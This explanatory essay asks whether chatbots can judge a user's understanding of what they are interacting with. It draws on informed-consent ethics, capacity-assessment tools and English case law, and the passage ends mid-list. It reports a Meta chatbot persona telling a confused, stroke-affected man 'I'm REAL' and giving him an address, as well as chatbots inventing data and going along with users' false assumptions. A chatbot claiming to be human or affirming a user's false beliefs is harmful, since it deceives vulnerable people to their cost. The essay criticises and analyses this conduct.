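# Can AI systems judge whether a user understands what they are interacting with?

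## Understanding, capacity and consent

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. People can use one without knowing that it is a program, that its answers may be false, or that it cannot meet them or care for them. Researchers have only recently asked whether a chatbot could detect this lack of understanding and whether it should try. These questions build on older work by doctors, lawyers and philosophers, who have long had to define when a person understands something well enough to make a decision about it. A death in New Jersey in March 2025 shows why that work is now relevant to chatbots.

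### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef of 76, had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost on a walk near his home. His wife Linda booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, reconstructs what happened from interviews with the family and the chat transcript. Wongbandue had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Facebook's owner, Meta, had designed as an older sister and confidante. On the evening of 25 March he set off to catch a train to Billie's supposed apartment in New York. He fell near a car park on the way and died three days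 later.

The whole transcript runs to about a thousand words. It began with a notice that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but Billie's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the name, though the profile also had the blue check mark that Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. Wongbandue conveyed, in often garbled messages, that he had had a stroke and was confused. When Billie's messages turned romantic, he held back a little and suggested meeting first. When Billie offered a visit, he asked whether she was kidding him, and then repeatedly asked whether she was real. Billie replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and then gave him a street address and a door code.

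Wongbandue was not sure of his false belief. He asked the chatbot more than once whether it was real, and it told him it was. His daughter Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home without that answer. Nobody can test her guess, but it is hard to think of a better moment for a correction than when he asked. The case does not show that misunderstanding is hard to detect, since there is no sign that anyone had set this program to look for it. Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which Horwitz read, did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people.

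Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, two members of the US Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), cited the death in letters to AI companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. They asked what each company does to assess whether older users and users with disabilities understand the limits of its products, including the difference between a reply from an AI and one from a human.

### Why a notice is not enough

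Meta had disclosed the relevant fact, but medical ethicists have long disputed the idea that disclosure is enough. Beauchamp and Faden (1995) report in *Informed Consent* that informed consent is usually analysed into five elements. Disclosure means that somebody supplies the facts, and understanding means that the person takes them in. Capacity means that the person can use the facts in deciding, and voluntariness means that nobody else controls the decision by pressure or manipulation. Authorisation means that the person knowingly gives permission, which is more than going along with what somebody proposes.

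Doctors have tended to reduce the list to its first item. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement, and most seem to have thought of consent as explaining things to the patient. On Beauchamp and Faden's account, staying silent after a truthful explanation is not consent, and it is hard to see why scrolling past a notice should count for more. They also distinguish a person's own informed authorisation from consent that is valid under an institution's rules. Tapping "agree" on a page of terms is consent in the institutional sense, but it may or may not be informed authorisation as well.

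People can misunderstand their situation even when it is explained plainly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the "therapeutic misconception" among people who join clinical trials. Many receive clear information in their own language but still fail to appreciate that they might get a placebo, or that the trial serves science and not necessarily their own health. They then overestimate how much taking part will benefit them. Someone who has read that a companion chatbot is software but still believes that it looks out for them is making a similar mistake.

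Philosophers disagree about what follows when someone still doesn't understand after a good explanation. Some hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent, particularly if the listener's own neglect caused the failure. Others reply that a doctor who sees that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk has a reason to explain it again, however good the first explanation was. A chatbot company might favor the first view, since a notice at the top of the chat gives users some opportunity to understand. But one main version of that view requires the absence of fraud, and "I'm REAL" is a false statement on the very point the notice was meant to settle. The second view would, oddly, reward companies for not checking whether users understand. If the duty to explain again begins when somebody discovers the misunderstanding, a company whose program never looks for misunderstanding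 never comes under that duty.

Talking to a chatbot is different from having an operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats informed consent as a requirement on substantial intrusions into a person's body or private sphere, and notes that US rules waive the information requirement for some research of minimal risk. Users don't need to pass an interview before asking a chatbot for a recipe. The stakes rise with what the user does afterwards. The senators' letters also mention Joe Riley, a 75-year-old who repeatedly put off recommended cancer treatment after relying on AI tools for medical advice. The five elements are a useful list of what can be missing, whether or not any law requires them of a chatbot.

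### The four abilities

Capacity is the element with the most developed theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* notes that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, so the question of capacity comes up only when someone has a reason to doubt it. In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso found four related abilities in the legal standards: understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, reasoning with the information, and expressing a choice. Suppose a chatbot has suggested that a user halve the dose of his blood-pressure tablets.

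Understanding means the user can grasp the facts and put them in their own words, for example, "It's a computer program, and it gets things wrong sometimes." Reciting the notice word for word would be much weaker evidence of understanding.

Appreciation means that the user sees that the facts apply to him, as when he says, "So it could be wrong about my tablets." A user can understand the facts without appreciating them. He might say, "I know these programs make mistakes, but mine knows me too well for that." *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) describes a hospital patient of 88 who lives alone and cannot get out of bed without help, but insists on going home. She may well understand her options, but she does not see what would happen to her at home.

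He shows reasoning in how he gets from the facts to a decision, as in "The pharmacist has my records and the program hasn't, so I'll go by what she tells me." He need not reach the decision a doctor would prefer. Barstow and colleagues ask only that a patient examine the relevant information rationally, and their standard example is the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Doctors should honour that refusal if the patient shows the four abilities.

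Expressing a choice is the simplest of them. A user does this by saying, for example, "I'll stay on the full dose until Friday and ask her then." A user who gives a different answer every few minutes, or who cannot settle on one, has not done so.

Of the four, appreciation seems to be the one chatbots make most difficult. A person can have sound opinions about AI in general but not apply them to the chatbot they talk to every evening.

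The transcript does not establish which ability Wongbandue lacked. He expressed a clear choice and kept to it all day, while his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip and his wife then tried to occupy him with errands and hid his phone. His messages contain some wary reasoning, but he was reasoning from a false premise. Appelbaum and Grisso hold that a fair assessment requires giving the patient proper information first, and then the chance to show their best mental functioning. Nobody met that condition on Messenger, where the one direct answer he received was false. His family had good reasons from outside the chat to worry about his capacity, but the chat alone would not prove that he lacked it.

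### Three different questions

People who ask whether somebody "understands" a chatbot may be asking whether the person understands it now, could understand it with help, or has a cognitive impairment, meaning a measurable decline in memory, attention, language or planning. The answer to one of these questions is often a poor guide to the others.

Linda Wongbandue did not at first understand what Billie was, though she was entirely able to, and one sentence was enough to explain it. She is a retired nurse, and nothing in Horwitz's account suggests any impairment. The day after her husband's fall, she looked at the messages from Billie and asked who this was. Her daughter told her it was an AI. "It's a what?" she answered, and then she understood.

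Conversely, a person with an impairment may still understand. A woman with early Alzheimer's disease might say, "That's the talking program my grandson put on for me. It muddles things, so I check with him." Barstow and colleagues report that 54 percent of people with Alzheimer's disease, across all stages, lack capacity for medical decisions, compared with 2.8 percent of healthy older adults. Nearly half of those with the diagnosis therefore keep that capacity. In *The MacCAT-T*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1997) tested a scored interview on psychiatric patients in hospital and on people in the community without mental illness. The patients did worse on average at understanding and reasoning, but many did as well as the community group.

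Some people do not understand at the moment but would with a little help. For example, a man whose stroke has damaged his language might read that "outputs of this large language model may be inaccurate" and not understand it. When his daughter tells him, "This is a machine. Nobody is typing," he might nod and say, "So there's no one there." Barstow and colleagues use the word "pseudo-incapacity" for the confusion that jargon causes in patients, and they advise doctors to deal with poor hearing, poor sight and language barriers before they question anyone's capacity.

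Help can also fail temporarily in someone with no lasting impairment. A woman of fifty, delirious with an infection, mistakes the voice of her phone's assistant for her dead sister's, and explanations don't correct her. A week later, after treatment, she is embarrassed by the mistake. Capacity can change over time and differ between decisions. Barstow and colleagues point out that a patient may be able to consent to a new medicine but not to high-risk abdominal surgery. By the same reasoning, a user might be capable of deciding to talk about football with a program but not of deciding whether to let it manage his savings.

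The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A person who lacks a fact needs an explanation, while one who has heard the fact but cannot use it needs support with the decision or somebody else's involvement. An impairment is a matter for a doctor and does not by itself show what the person believes a chatbot to be. A program that screened for impairment and treated the result as a measure of understanding would have wrongly cleared Linda Wongbandue and wrongly flagged the woman with the helpful grandson.

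### What a language model has to go on

The programs behind current chatbots are language models. The senators' letters quote a US Federal Trade Commission definition, which says that such a system responds to a user's prompt with "statistically-probable outputs". The model takes in the conversation so far and the developer's instructions, such as a description of the persona, and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply "I'm REAL" is therefore unsurprising. When a man has just asked a flirtatious character for reassurance, a reassuring line is a probable continuation, and no step in the basic procedure compares that line with the facts.

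A model has limited evidence about whether a user understands what they are interacting with. On its own, it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, though some products store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. In a written chat, it cannot see the user's face or hear their tone of voice, and it has no medical record to consult or spouse to ask. Even if a notice appeared on the screen, the text does not show whether anyone read it.

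This is thin evidence, though doctors also judge capacity largely from talk. According to Barstow and colleagues, they do so intuitively at every visit. They can assume capacity if the conversation shows basic logic, but should look harder when it stops making sense or when a patient readily agrees to something risky without weighing it. A model can look for similar signs in a transcript if instructed to. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes a prompt close to this, which tells a model to consider "the entire dialogue so far" between a user and a chatbot and judge whether the user appears to hold delusional or distorted beliefs. The model can answer none, emotional dependence, sentient AI, or spiritual or messianic belief. It must also rate its confidence as high or low and recommend how the chatbot should reply.

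Wongbandue would fit that scheme badly, because he believed he was talking to a woman across the river, not to a sentient AI. A model with those four labels might have reported emotional dependence or nothing, and either way would have missed that he did not know he was talking to an AI.

The evidence in his case was also split between his family and the program. His family knew that he had got lost on a walk, had been confused and had an appointment for a screening, but they didn't know about Billie until the day after he fell. His messages to the program mentioned a stroke and repeated the same question, and the program could have obtained the other information only by asking him.

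## What a user needs to know about an AI system, and what users believe

To find out what Thongbue Wongbandue took Billie to be, a program would have had to ask him and have a way to judge his answer. "Do you understand this chatbot?" is too vague a question, because almost nobody understands a chatbot fully, but most people understand one well enough for simple uses such as getting a recipe. Judging understanding requires a short list of facts that the person must be able to understand for the decision in hand, which English lawyers call the "relevant information". An English judge has written such a list for using the internet, and it is a useful model for chatbots.

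### The list in Re A

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs disputes about whether an adult can make a particular decision. To have capacity, the person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, and use and weigh it. Mr Justice Cobb decided *Re A (Capacity: Social Media and Internet Use: Best Interests)* in the Court of Protection in February 2019. A case note on the appeal in a linked case, *B v A Local Authority* (2019), describes A as a man with learning disabilities who had shared intimate photographs of himself online and shown an interest in extreme pornography.

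Cobb first had to decide whether going online was a decision of its own or just part of wider decisions about A's care and his contact with other people. He held that it was separate. As Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, social media and the internet* explains, he feared that a court which lumped them together would take away more of a disabled person's freedom than it needed to. He then listed six things that a person must be able to understand:

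1. Whatever you share online can spread further, even to strangers, and you may not know about it or be able to stop it.
2. Some sites have privacy and location settings, which let you limit who sees your details and pictures.
3. If you post or pass on rude or offensive material, you may upset other people.
4. People you know only from the internet may be lying about who they are, and someone who calls himself your friend may not be friendly.
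5. Some of those people may be dangerous. They may deceive you, exploit you for sex or money, or want to hurt you.
6. If you look at or share extremely rude or offensive material, you may be committing a crime and the police may come after you.

Cobb deliberately used plain wording, choosing "rude or offensive" because people with learning disabilities would easily understand it to cover sexual material as well as insults. He required a person to know that privacy settings exist and to be able to decide, with support, whether to use them, but not to know how they work.

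Cobb also limited the list to the "salient" facts. Earlier judges had warned against overloading such tests. Each added item makes the test harder to pass, and Cobb was aware that a finding of incapacity would significantly restrict a person's freedom to use the internet.

One proposed item was that internet use can harm the user psychologically. Cobb accepted that it can be addictive and that some sites can distort a viewer's idea of a healthy relationship, but he left the item out because many capable users never consider this risk or don't care about it.

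That reasoning has two problems. Many capable adults ignore privacy settings, yet those stayed on the list, and ignoring a risk hardly shows that someone couldn't understand it. The exclusion makes more sense as a claim about salience. If capable people routinely go online without thinking about a certain fact, then it plays little part in that decision, and it would be unfair to expect only people whose capacity has been questioned to know it. This reading still doesn't easily explain why privacy settings stayed on the list.

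### How later courts have used it

B, the woman in the linked case, was 31 and had learning difficulties. She had used social media to share intimate pictures of herself, and had formed a relationship through it with a man of 71 who had a conviction for sexual offences. She wanted to live with him and start a family. Cobb applied his list and found that she did not understand who was a stranger online and did not consider that strangers might lie to her or harm her. He made only an interim declaration that she lacked capacity, because she might gain it with help.

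The Official Solicitor, acting for B, appealed on the ground that some of the items, such as the risk of offending others or committing a crime, had nothing to do with B. The Court of Appeal dismissed this part of the appeal because it challenged the judge's reasoning and not his order. But Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Sex, social media and 'silos'* reports that the court called any such list "no more than guidance to be adapted to the facts of the particular case". The local authority had already conceded that items would be irrelevant if they concerned things B had never done, did not intend to do and was unlikely to do. The judges also warned against setting the test so high that it discriminates against people with a mental disability.

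They also wrote, about B's capacity to consent to sex, that the assessment "is not a general knowledge test". That remark rests on parts of the Act that apply to every decision. B had to be able to understand the facts about sexually transmitted infections when somebody explained them, remember them for a time, and use them in deciding. She did not have to know them already or keep them permanently in mind. The psychiatrist who assessed her accepted in evidence that she had not asked B about condoms. The court made no finding about this, but an assessor who never raises a fact is badly placed to report that someone cannot understand it. A program that discovers a gap in a user's knowledge is in the same position until it has tried explaining the missing fact.

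A history of bad decisions doesn't prove that someone lacks capacity either. Keehan (2021), in *Re AA*, considered an autistic man of 20 who had sent a naked photograph to a man he was in an online relationship with. When the man pressed for more explicit pictures, AA ended the relationship and blocked him. A psychiatrist thought that AA could not apply his knowledge of a risk in one situation to another, and so lacked capacity to use the internet. The judge disagreed, because for many months there had been no evidence of AA putting himself at risk online. Whether or not the psychiatrist was right about AA, the same worry would apply to chatbots. Someone might learn that Billie is a program but not realize that the next chatbot, with a different name and face, is one too.

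*Re A* is still good law. In March 2026 Judge Hilder followed it in *XY, Re* and held that relatives' authority over a disabled man's leisure and social activities did not extend to his internet use. No court appears to have ruled yet on capacity to use a chatbot. A judge who had to could start from Cobb's warning that people online may not be who they say they are. That is close to what happened to Wongbandue, although Cobb was assuming that there is a person at the other end, honest or not.

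### A comparable list for chatbots

Cobb's method might give five items for a chatbot, in similarly plain words:

1. It is a computer program. Nobody is typing the answers.
2. It can tell you things that are not true, and it may sound just as sure of them.
3. It cannot meet you. It cannot do things for you outside the chat either, unless someone has connected it to tools for doing them.
4. The company may keep what you type.
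5. A company runs it, and that company decides how it behaves.

A user doesn't need to know that a language model computes probabilities for the next word, just as A didn't need to know how a privacy setting works.

The item about tools is the hardest to keep accurate. A program that only produces text cannot book a table, but the same program may be able to if it has access to a browser and a payment card. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, give an example from 2023, when OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running code. At first only paying subscribers could switch it on, and later it became a default feature. Whether a user was right to believe that the chatbot could run code therefore depended at first on their subscription. Anyone judging a user's answer has to know what that user's version can do.

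The items also change in importance with what the person is using the chatbot for.

| What the user needs to grasp | Homework question | Companion app | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a program | Matters little | Matters most | No doctor or nurse has read the question |
| It can state falsehoods | Matters most | Includes falsehoods about itself | Matters most: check before changing treatment |
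| It cannot meet you, or act without tools | Matters little | Matters most: it will not visit | It may be unable to call for help |
| The company may keep what you type | Matters if the user gives personal details | Matters: users may confide a great deal | Matters: messages may describe illnesses |
| A company runs it | Matters little | The company can change or withdraw the character | It may have no connection with your own doctor |

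What a user needs to know about an AI system depends on what they use it for. A girl who asks about the causes of the First World War needs to know that the answer may be wrong. If she thinks a teacher is typing it, her mistake matters little. On the approach in *B v A Local Authority*, most of the list could be left out in her case. For someone who talks to a companion app every night, the same mistake could affect where he travels, whom he confides in and what he spends. A patient asking about medication may know that he is writing to a program and still assume that a nurse reviews the conversation.

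Cobb might have objected to this division by purpose, since he thought it impractical and unnecessary to assess internet use for socialising separately from use for entertainment or information. That is sensible for a court that has to make one order covering a person's whole online life. But a chatbot's developers can make the relevant information depend on the conversation, and they have good reason to, because a chat about football can turn into a romance or a consultation without the user opening a different app. For example, once Billie gave Wongbandue a street address, the most important fact on the list was that the chatbot could not meet him.

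### What patients and programmers believed

Ellis, Hamer and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Perceptions of Chatbot Supervision in Health Care Settings*, tested something close to the first item. They approached 3,089 people who had exchanged at least three messages with a large health system's chatbot between July 2022 and September 2023, and 617 replied. About two thirds of the respondents correctly said that the chatbot was a computer program with nobody supervising it. Of the other 209, 101 thought a person was watching over the computer in real time, 74 did not know, and 34 thought the chatbot was a real person.

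Ellis and colleagues count all 209 as having misclassified the chatbot, but these people were in different positions. Only 34, or about one respondent in eighteen, made the mistake that people usually worry about. A sentence of explanation may be enough for someone who answers "I don't know". The 101 are perhaps the most worrying group for a hospital. They knew they were using a computer, so they would pass a test that asked only about that, but one of them might type that his chest hurts and then wait for the person he believes is watching to do something. The chatbot probably added to the confusion by describing itself as a "virtual assistant", which is also a job title for people who do office work remotely.

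The odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were about six times as high among people with more than a four-year degree as among people who had gone no further than high school. Age was a much weaker predictor. The odds were lower for people aged 65 and over than for those under 35, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the two groups did equally well. These figures don't describe patients in general, because only a fifth of those approached replied and the researchers deliberately oversampled people from ethnic minorities.

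Even people who ask a chatbot for help with programming may misunderstand what it can do. O'Brien and colleagues looked for misconceptions in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that anonymous users had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot handled only text. It could not open web pages, run code or recall an earlier conversation, so a request that assumed one of these abilities suggested a possible misconception. Language models screened 11,429 English conversations involving the programming language Python, and the researchers checked the ones the models picked out. After removing duplicates and conversations in other languages, they had 754 left, and they found at least one possible misconception in 450 of them.

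The most common belief, in 221 conversations, was that the chatbot could read a web page or some other online source. In 85 conversations the user treated it as a calculator, in 84 the user asked it to run code, and in 62 the user wanted a picture, a plot or other non-text output. Four other types each appeared in five to eight conversations. One user, for example, told the chatbot to copy code to the clipboard.

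The 60 percent figure covers only the 754 conversations that the models had selected because they looked suspicious. The 450 are about 4 percent of all 11,429 conversations, though the screening probably missed some. In an earlier random sample of 500, which the researchers coded with a broader scheme, 50 showed signs of a misconception. Users who made a request did not necessarily believe the chatbot could fulfil it. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, some may have been trying things out. The researchers also dropped some types of misconception because they could not agree on what users meant. For example, when a user asked whether a program "works", the annotators couldn't tell whether the user thought the chatbot would run it.

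The replies often left the mistake uncorrected. One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The chatbot had not seen the data and made up some of the column names. When the program failed, the chatbot told the user to check that those columns existed. O'Brien and colleagues found an explicit statement such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access" in only about a quarter of the conversations about online sources, although their word search would have missed subtler corrections. Like Billie's "I'm REAL", these replies went along with a user's false assumption, though with much less at stake. Many current chatbots can search the web and run code, so some of these beliefs would now be true.

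### Beliefs about consciousness

A user may also believe that the chatbot has feelings. In a survey of 300 US residents that the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, a majority saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT has subjective experiences. That is a weak claim, which a cautious philosopher might also accept. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports that the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who presumably knows all five items on the list above, has since suggested in an op-ed that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, may be conscious.

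"It has no feelings" would therefore be a poor sixth item on the list. Informed people disagree about it, so an assessor who treated one answer as correct would be grading users on a disputed question in the philosophy of mind. The other facts are true whether or not the system has feelings. A user can be unsure whether Billie feels anything and still know that Billie has no apartment in New York. If a man thinks the program is conscious and therefore expects it to be at the door, he is mistaken about what it can do, which the list already covers.

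### People with dementia and social robots

Surveys depend on people reporting their own beliefs, which someone with dementia may find hard to do. The closest body of evidence on what people with dementia make of talking or lifelike machines comes from robots. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies of 558 people with dementia who spent time with physical robots, most of them shaped like animals. The reviewers found six patterns of response:

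- People credited robots with living bodies. Some thought that a robot was sick when it was merely off.
- They gave robots an age or a sex. One person put Pepper, a humanoid robot, at eleven or twelve.
- They saw thoughts and feelings in a robot's behaviour. A man named Max took the cooing and nodding of Paro, a robotic seal, to mean that it liked him.
- They gave robots a role in their lives, such as pet, child or student.
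- They felt sorry for robots and looked after them. When a baby robot cried, one woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy.
- Their view of what the robot was shifted between machine and living thing, in one case from day to day.

Wang and colleagues do not read these six responses as signs of a false belief. People without dementia also name robots, scold them and feel sorry for them. They may be going along with a pretence that they could drop at any moment, as theatregoers do. One care-home resident said of a robotic cat, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" An observer who wrote down only the first half of that remark would have wrongly concluded that she thought the cat was real.

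Wang and colleagues think the problem begins when the person does not know there is a pretence, but the studies gave them little way to tell when that was so. Most of the reports came from carers and researchers, not the people with dementia. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff had introduced the robot, and in one of those the staff treated it as a human baby. Thirteen described how staff talked about the robot during the sessions, and in five of these they kept up the illusion that it was alive. If a resident then rocks the robot and talks to it as a baby, she may believe it is one, or she may be enjoying herself or just being polite to the staff.

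Wang and colleagues suggest that people form a quick, automatic impression of a robot and may then correct it through slower reasoning. In dementia, the balance between the two may vary with the situation, so that a purr or a turn of the head is sometimes enough to make the robot seem alive. This would explain why one participant recognised a robotic cat as a robot on some days and thought it was real on others. This explanation is their interpretation, and the studies they reviewed could not establish which features of a robot cause which beliefs.

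The problem is probably worse with chatbots than with these robots. A robotic cat is hard under its fur and has a battery compartment, but a chatbot's messages can look just like a person's on the same screen. Users' shifting beliefs are also a problem for any test. English law requires only that the person can retain the information for long enough to decide, not that they remain aware of it permanently. Someone might understand at ten in the morning that Billie is a program, sensibly decide to go on chatting, and have forgotten that it is a program by the time the invitation arrives in the evening. A single check when the user first opens the app would miss this.

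### The therapeutic misconception

Users can also be right about what a chatbot is but wrong about what it is doing for them. Participants in clinical trials can make a similar mistake, called the therapeutic misconception. Paul Appelbaum and two colleagues coined the term in 1982, in work on psychiatric patients who expected a research study to give them whatever treatment suited them best. Their expectation was reasonable because doctors normally choose treatments that way, but it did not hold in the study.

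In 2023 Zoha Khawaja and Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon extended the idea to mental-health chatbots, arguing that users may overestimate how much therapeutic help a chatbot can give and underestimate its limits. The parallel is good but not exact. A patient in a trial does have a doctor, who has scientific aims as well as a duty to the patient. A person using a therapy chatbot may have no clinician at all, although the chatbot's sympathetic questions and daily check-ins resemble a clinician's. He may assume that somebody is following his progress, would notice if he stopped writing, and would step in if he mentioned suicide. The 101 patients who thought a person was watching the hospital's chatbot held a similar belief.

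This is usually a failure of appreciation, so checking against the general list will not reveal it. For a therapy app, the relevant information should probably include a sentence such as "No therapist is looking after you here," if that is true. If clinicians do read the messages, the user needs to know when they read them and what they will do.

### How high to set the standard

When a standard requires more, a larger share of capable adults will fail it, and small changes in wording can make a large difference. If the health system had required its patients to know that the chatbot was a program with nobody supervising it, 34 percent of the 617 who answered Ellis and colleagues would have failed. If it had required them to know only that the chatbot was not a real person, about 18 percent of the same patients would have failed, including those who said they didn't know. If the standard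 had excluded only those who believed that the chatbot was a person, the figure would have been about 6 percent.

A demanding test of what people already know would also fail less educated people more often, because education strongly predicted the right answer. The Court of Appeal's approach is to assess what a person can understand after an explanation, which avoids much of this problem. The patient survey and the WildChat study show how many people did not know something, but did not measure whether they could understand it once it was explained. Most of the 209 patients probably did understand once the researchers told them.

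Yet a very low standard would classify the people who most need help as understanding the system. A man can say "it's a computer program" without hesitation and still expect the program to attend his daughter's wedding.

Emotional dependence is the hardest case. The Mental Capacity Act counts the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision as relevant information, and it is foreseeable that a lonely person will come to depend on a program designed as a confidante. Cobb, however, left psychological harm off his list because so many capable users ignore it. Americans do seem to recognize the risk in other people's use of chatbots. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, a Pew Research Center report (Yam, 2026), found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. But someone can hold that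 opinion without applying it to the companion on his own phone. If capable users disregard the risk when they sign up, then on Cobb's reasoning nobody could require a man with early dementia to weigh it either, even though he may have more to lose.

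## How clinicians test capacity to decide

Clinicians can use a capacity instrument to test whether someone grasps a list of facts. The instrument is a structured interview with scoring rules that helps them judge whether the person can make a particular decision. The best known are the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tools, the MacCAT-T for consent to treatment and the MacCAT-CR for consent to clinical research. Both cover understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice.

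### A MacCAT-T interview

In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021) used the MacCAT-T with 76 patients in Japan who were about to start taking a drug for Alzheimer's disease, usually donepezil. A psychiatrist first told each patient the diagnosis and explained the drug's advantages and disadvantages to the patient and the family. A psychologist then went through the information again from a standard script and asked the patient to explain it.

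The script described the disease, the treatment, and the treatment's benefits and risks. For donepezil, the last part listed two benefits and two risks: the drug can slow memory loss and help the patient go on living independently, but it may upset the stomach and disturb sleep. Patients got 2 points for covering a part adequately, 1 for covering some of it, and 0 for an insufficient answer. If the first answer was poor, the psychologist repeated the explanation and encouraged the patient to try again.

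The next questions test appreciation, which is whether the patient accepts that the diagnosis applies to them and that the drug might help them. A patient who repeats every fact about Alzheimer's disease and then adds, "But I'm only getting old, like everybody else," would get full marks for understanding but few for appreciation.

To assess reasoning, the interviewer notes whether the patient can name consequences of the treatment, compare having it with going without, and foresee its effects on everyday life, and whether the final choice follows from what the patient has said. The interviewer also records how clearly the patient states that choice.

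| Part of the interview | What the interviewer looks for | MacCAT-T score | MacCAT-CR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person can restate the facts | 0 to 6 | 0 to 26 |
| Appreciation | The person applies the facts to their own case | 0 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| Reasoning | The person compares options and draws consequences | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| Expressing a choice | The person states a clear decision | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

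Kato and colleagues estimate that the MacCAT-T takes 15 to 20 minutes. *Assessing capacity to consent for research in cognitively impaired older patients* (Gilbert, Bosquet and colleagues, 2017) reports about 20 minutes for the MacCAT-CR. Thirteen of the MacCAT-CR's 21 questions test understanding, which seems reasonable because people who join a trial have more to understand than ordinary patients do. For example, they need to know that chance may decide which treatment they get.

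Kato and colleagues' patients did best at expressing a choice, averaging 1.8 out of 2. They averaged 0.7 out of 2 on understanding the drug's benefits and risks, even though both the psychiatrist and the psychologist had explained these to them. They also scored less than half the available points for comparing the options. A firm decision is therefore very weak evidence that someone understands what they have decided, and the same is presumably true when a user types "Yes, I want to carry on" under a notice.

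Patients with anxiety scored lower on every part, averaging 1.9 out of 4 on appreciation, compared with 2.9 for the other patients. Kato and colleagues suggest that reducing anxiety might improve capacity, but some patients may have become anxious because they couldn't follow the explanation. Appreciation scores did not correlate significantly with the severity of the dementia or with the cognitive tests. Only eight patients had moderate dementia and none had severe dementia, so a study that included more severe cases might have found a link. Still, a memory test would have been a poor way to find the patients with mild disease who did not apply the facts to themselves.

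### Why there is no total score or pass mark

Adding up the four MacCAT-T scores would give a misleading total, because good marks on some abilities can make up for a fundamental mistake on another. A man might score 6 for understanding, 8 for reasoning and 2 for his choice, but 0 for appreciation because he is sure that the hospital has mixed up his scan with someone else's. His total would be 16 out of 20. A woman with scores of 4, 5, 2 and 3, in the same order, would total only 14, although she knows that she is ill and has a fair idea of what the drug might do for her.

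*Determining when impairment constitutes incapacity for informed consent in schizophrenia research* (Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2007) also gives a legal reason for not relying on scores alone. Legal requirements for each ability vary between jurisdictions, and some studies demand more of a participant than others. The assessor therefore has to judge capacity by considering the scores together with everything else known about the person.

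Scores are fairly consistent between raters. Two of the researchers independently scored 36 recorded MacCAT-CR interviews, and their agreement was 0.93 for understanding, 0.89 for appreciation and 0.84 for reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters need preparation to agree this closely. Before Kato and colleagues began their study, five psychologists scored recordings of the same pilot interviews, discussed their differences and wrote a scoring manual.

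Those figures show that two people will score the same answers alike, but not that the person would give the same answers next month. In *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research*, Dunn and colleagues (2006) found test-retest figures, which compare a person's scores on two occasions, for only four of the ten research instruments they reviewed. These ranged from -0.15 to 0.77. The negative figure came from one part of the MacCAT-CR in a study of women with depression. It may not mean that the women's abilities fluctuated, because a correlation can be low when nearly everyone scores high both times.

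Kim and colleagues also looked for a cut-off score on the understanding scale that would match psychiatrists' judgments of capacity. Psychiatrists experienced in capacity assessment watched recordings of 101 of the interviews without knowing the scores, and by majority judged 25 of the people incapable of consenting. When the researchers counted everyone who scored 15 or less out of 26 as incapable, they identified 56 percent of those 25 people and flagged none of the others. With a cut-off of 21, they identified 88 percent, but also flagged about 32 percent of the people the psychiatrists thought capable.

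No cut-off did very well at both catching people who didn't understand and avoiding false alarms. A researcher planning a dangerous trial might accept many false alarms to catch nearly everyone who doesn't understand, but one with a harmless questionnaire has little reason to. Some of the apparent errors may have been the psychiatrists' own, since their agreement was 0.69 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

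### Choosing what to ask about

Someone has to write new understanding questions for each decision. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025) did this for lecanemab and donanemab, two drugs for early Alzheimer's disease that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts vote separately, see how the group voted, and vote again. Twenty-five experts took part in the first round and 21 in the second. For each drug, they had to pick the seven facts that mattered most: three about its features, two about its benefits and two about its risks.

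There were 36 candidate facts about lecanemab. The experts settled on these seven:

- The patient has an infusion every two weeks.
- The drug goes into a vein, at a clinic.
- The patient needs three to five brain scans in the first year.
- Thinking and memory decline 25 to 47 percent less than with a placebo.
- Everyday functioning declines 37 percent less than with a placebo.
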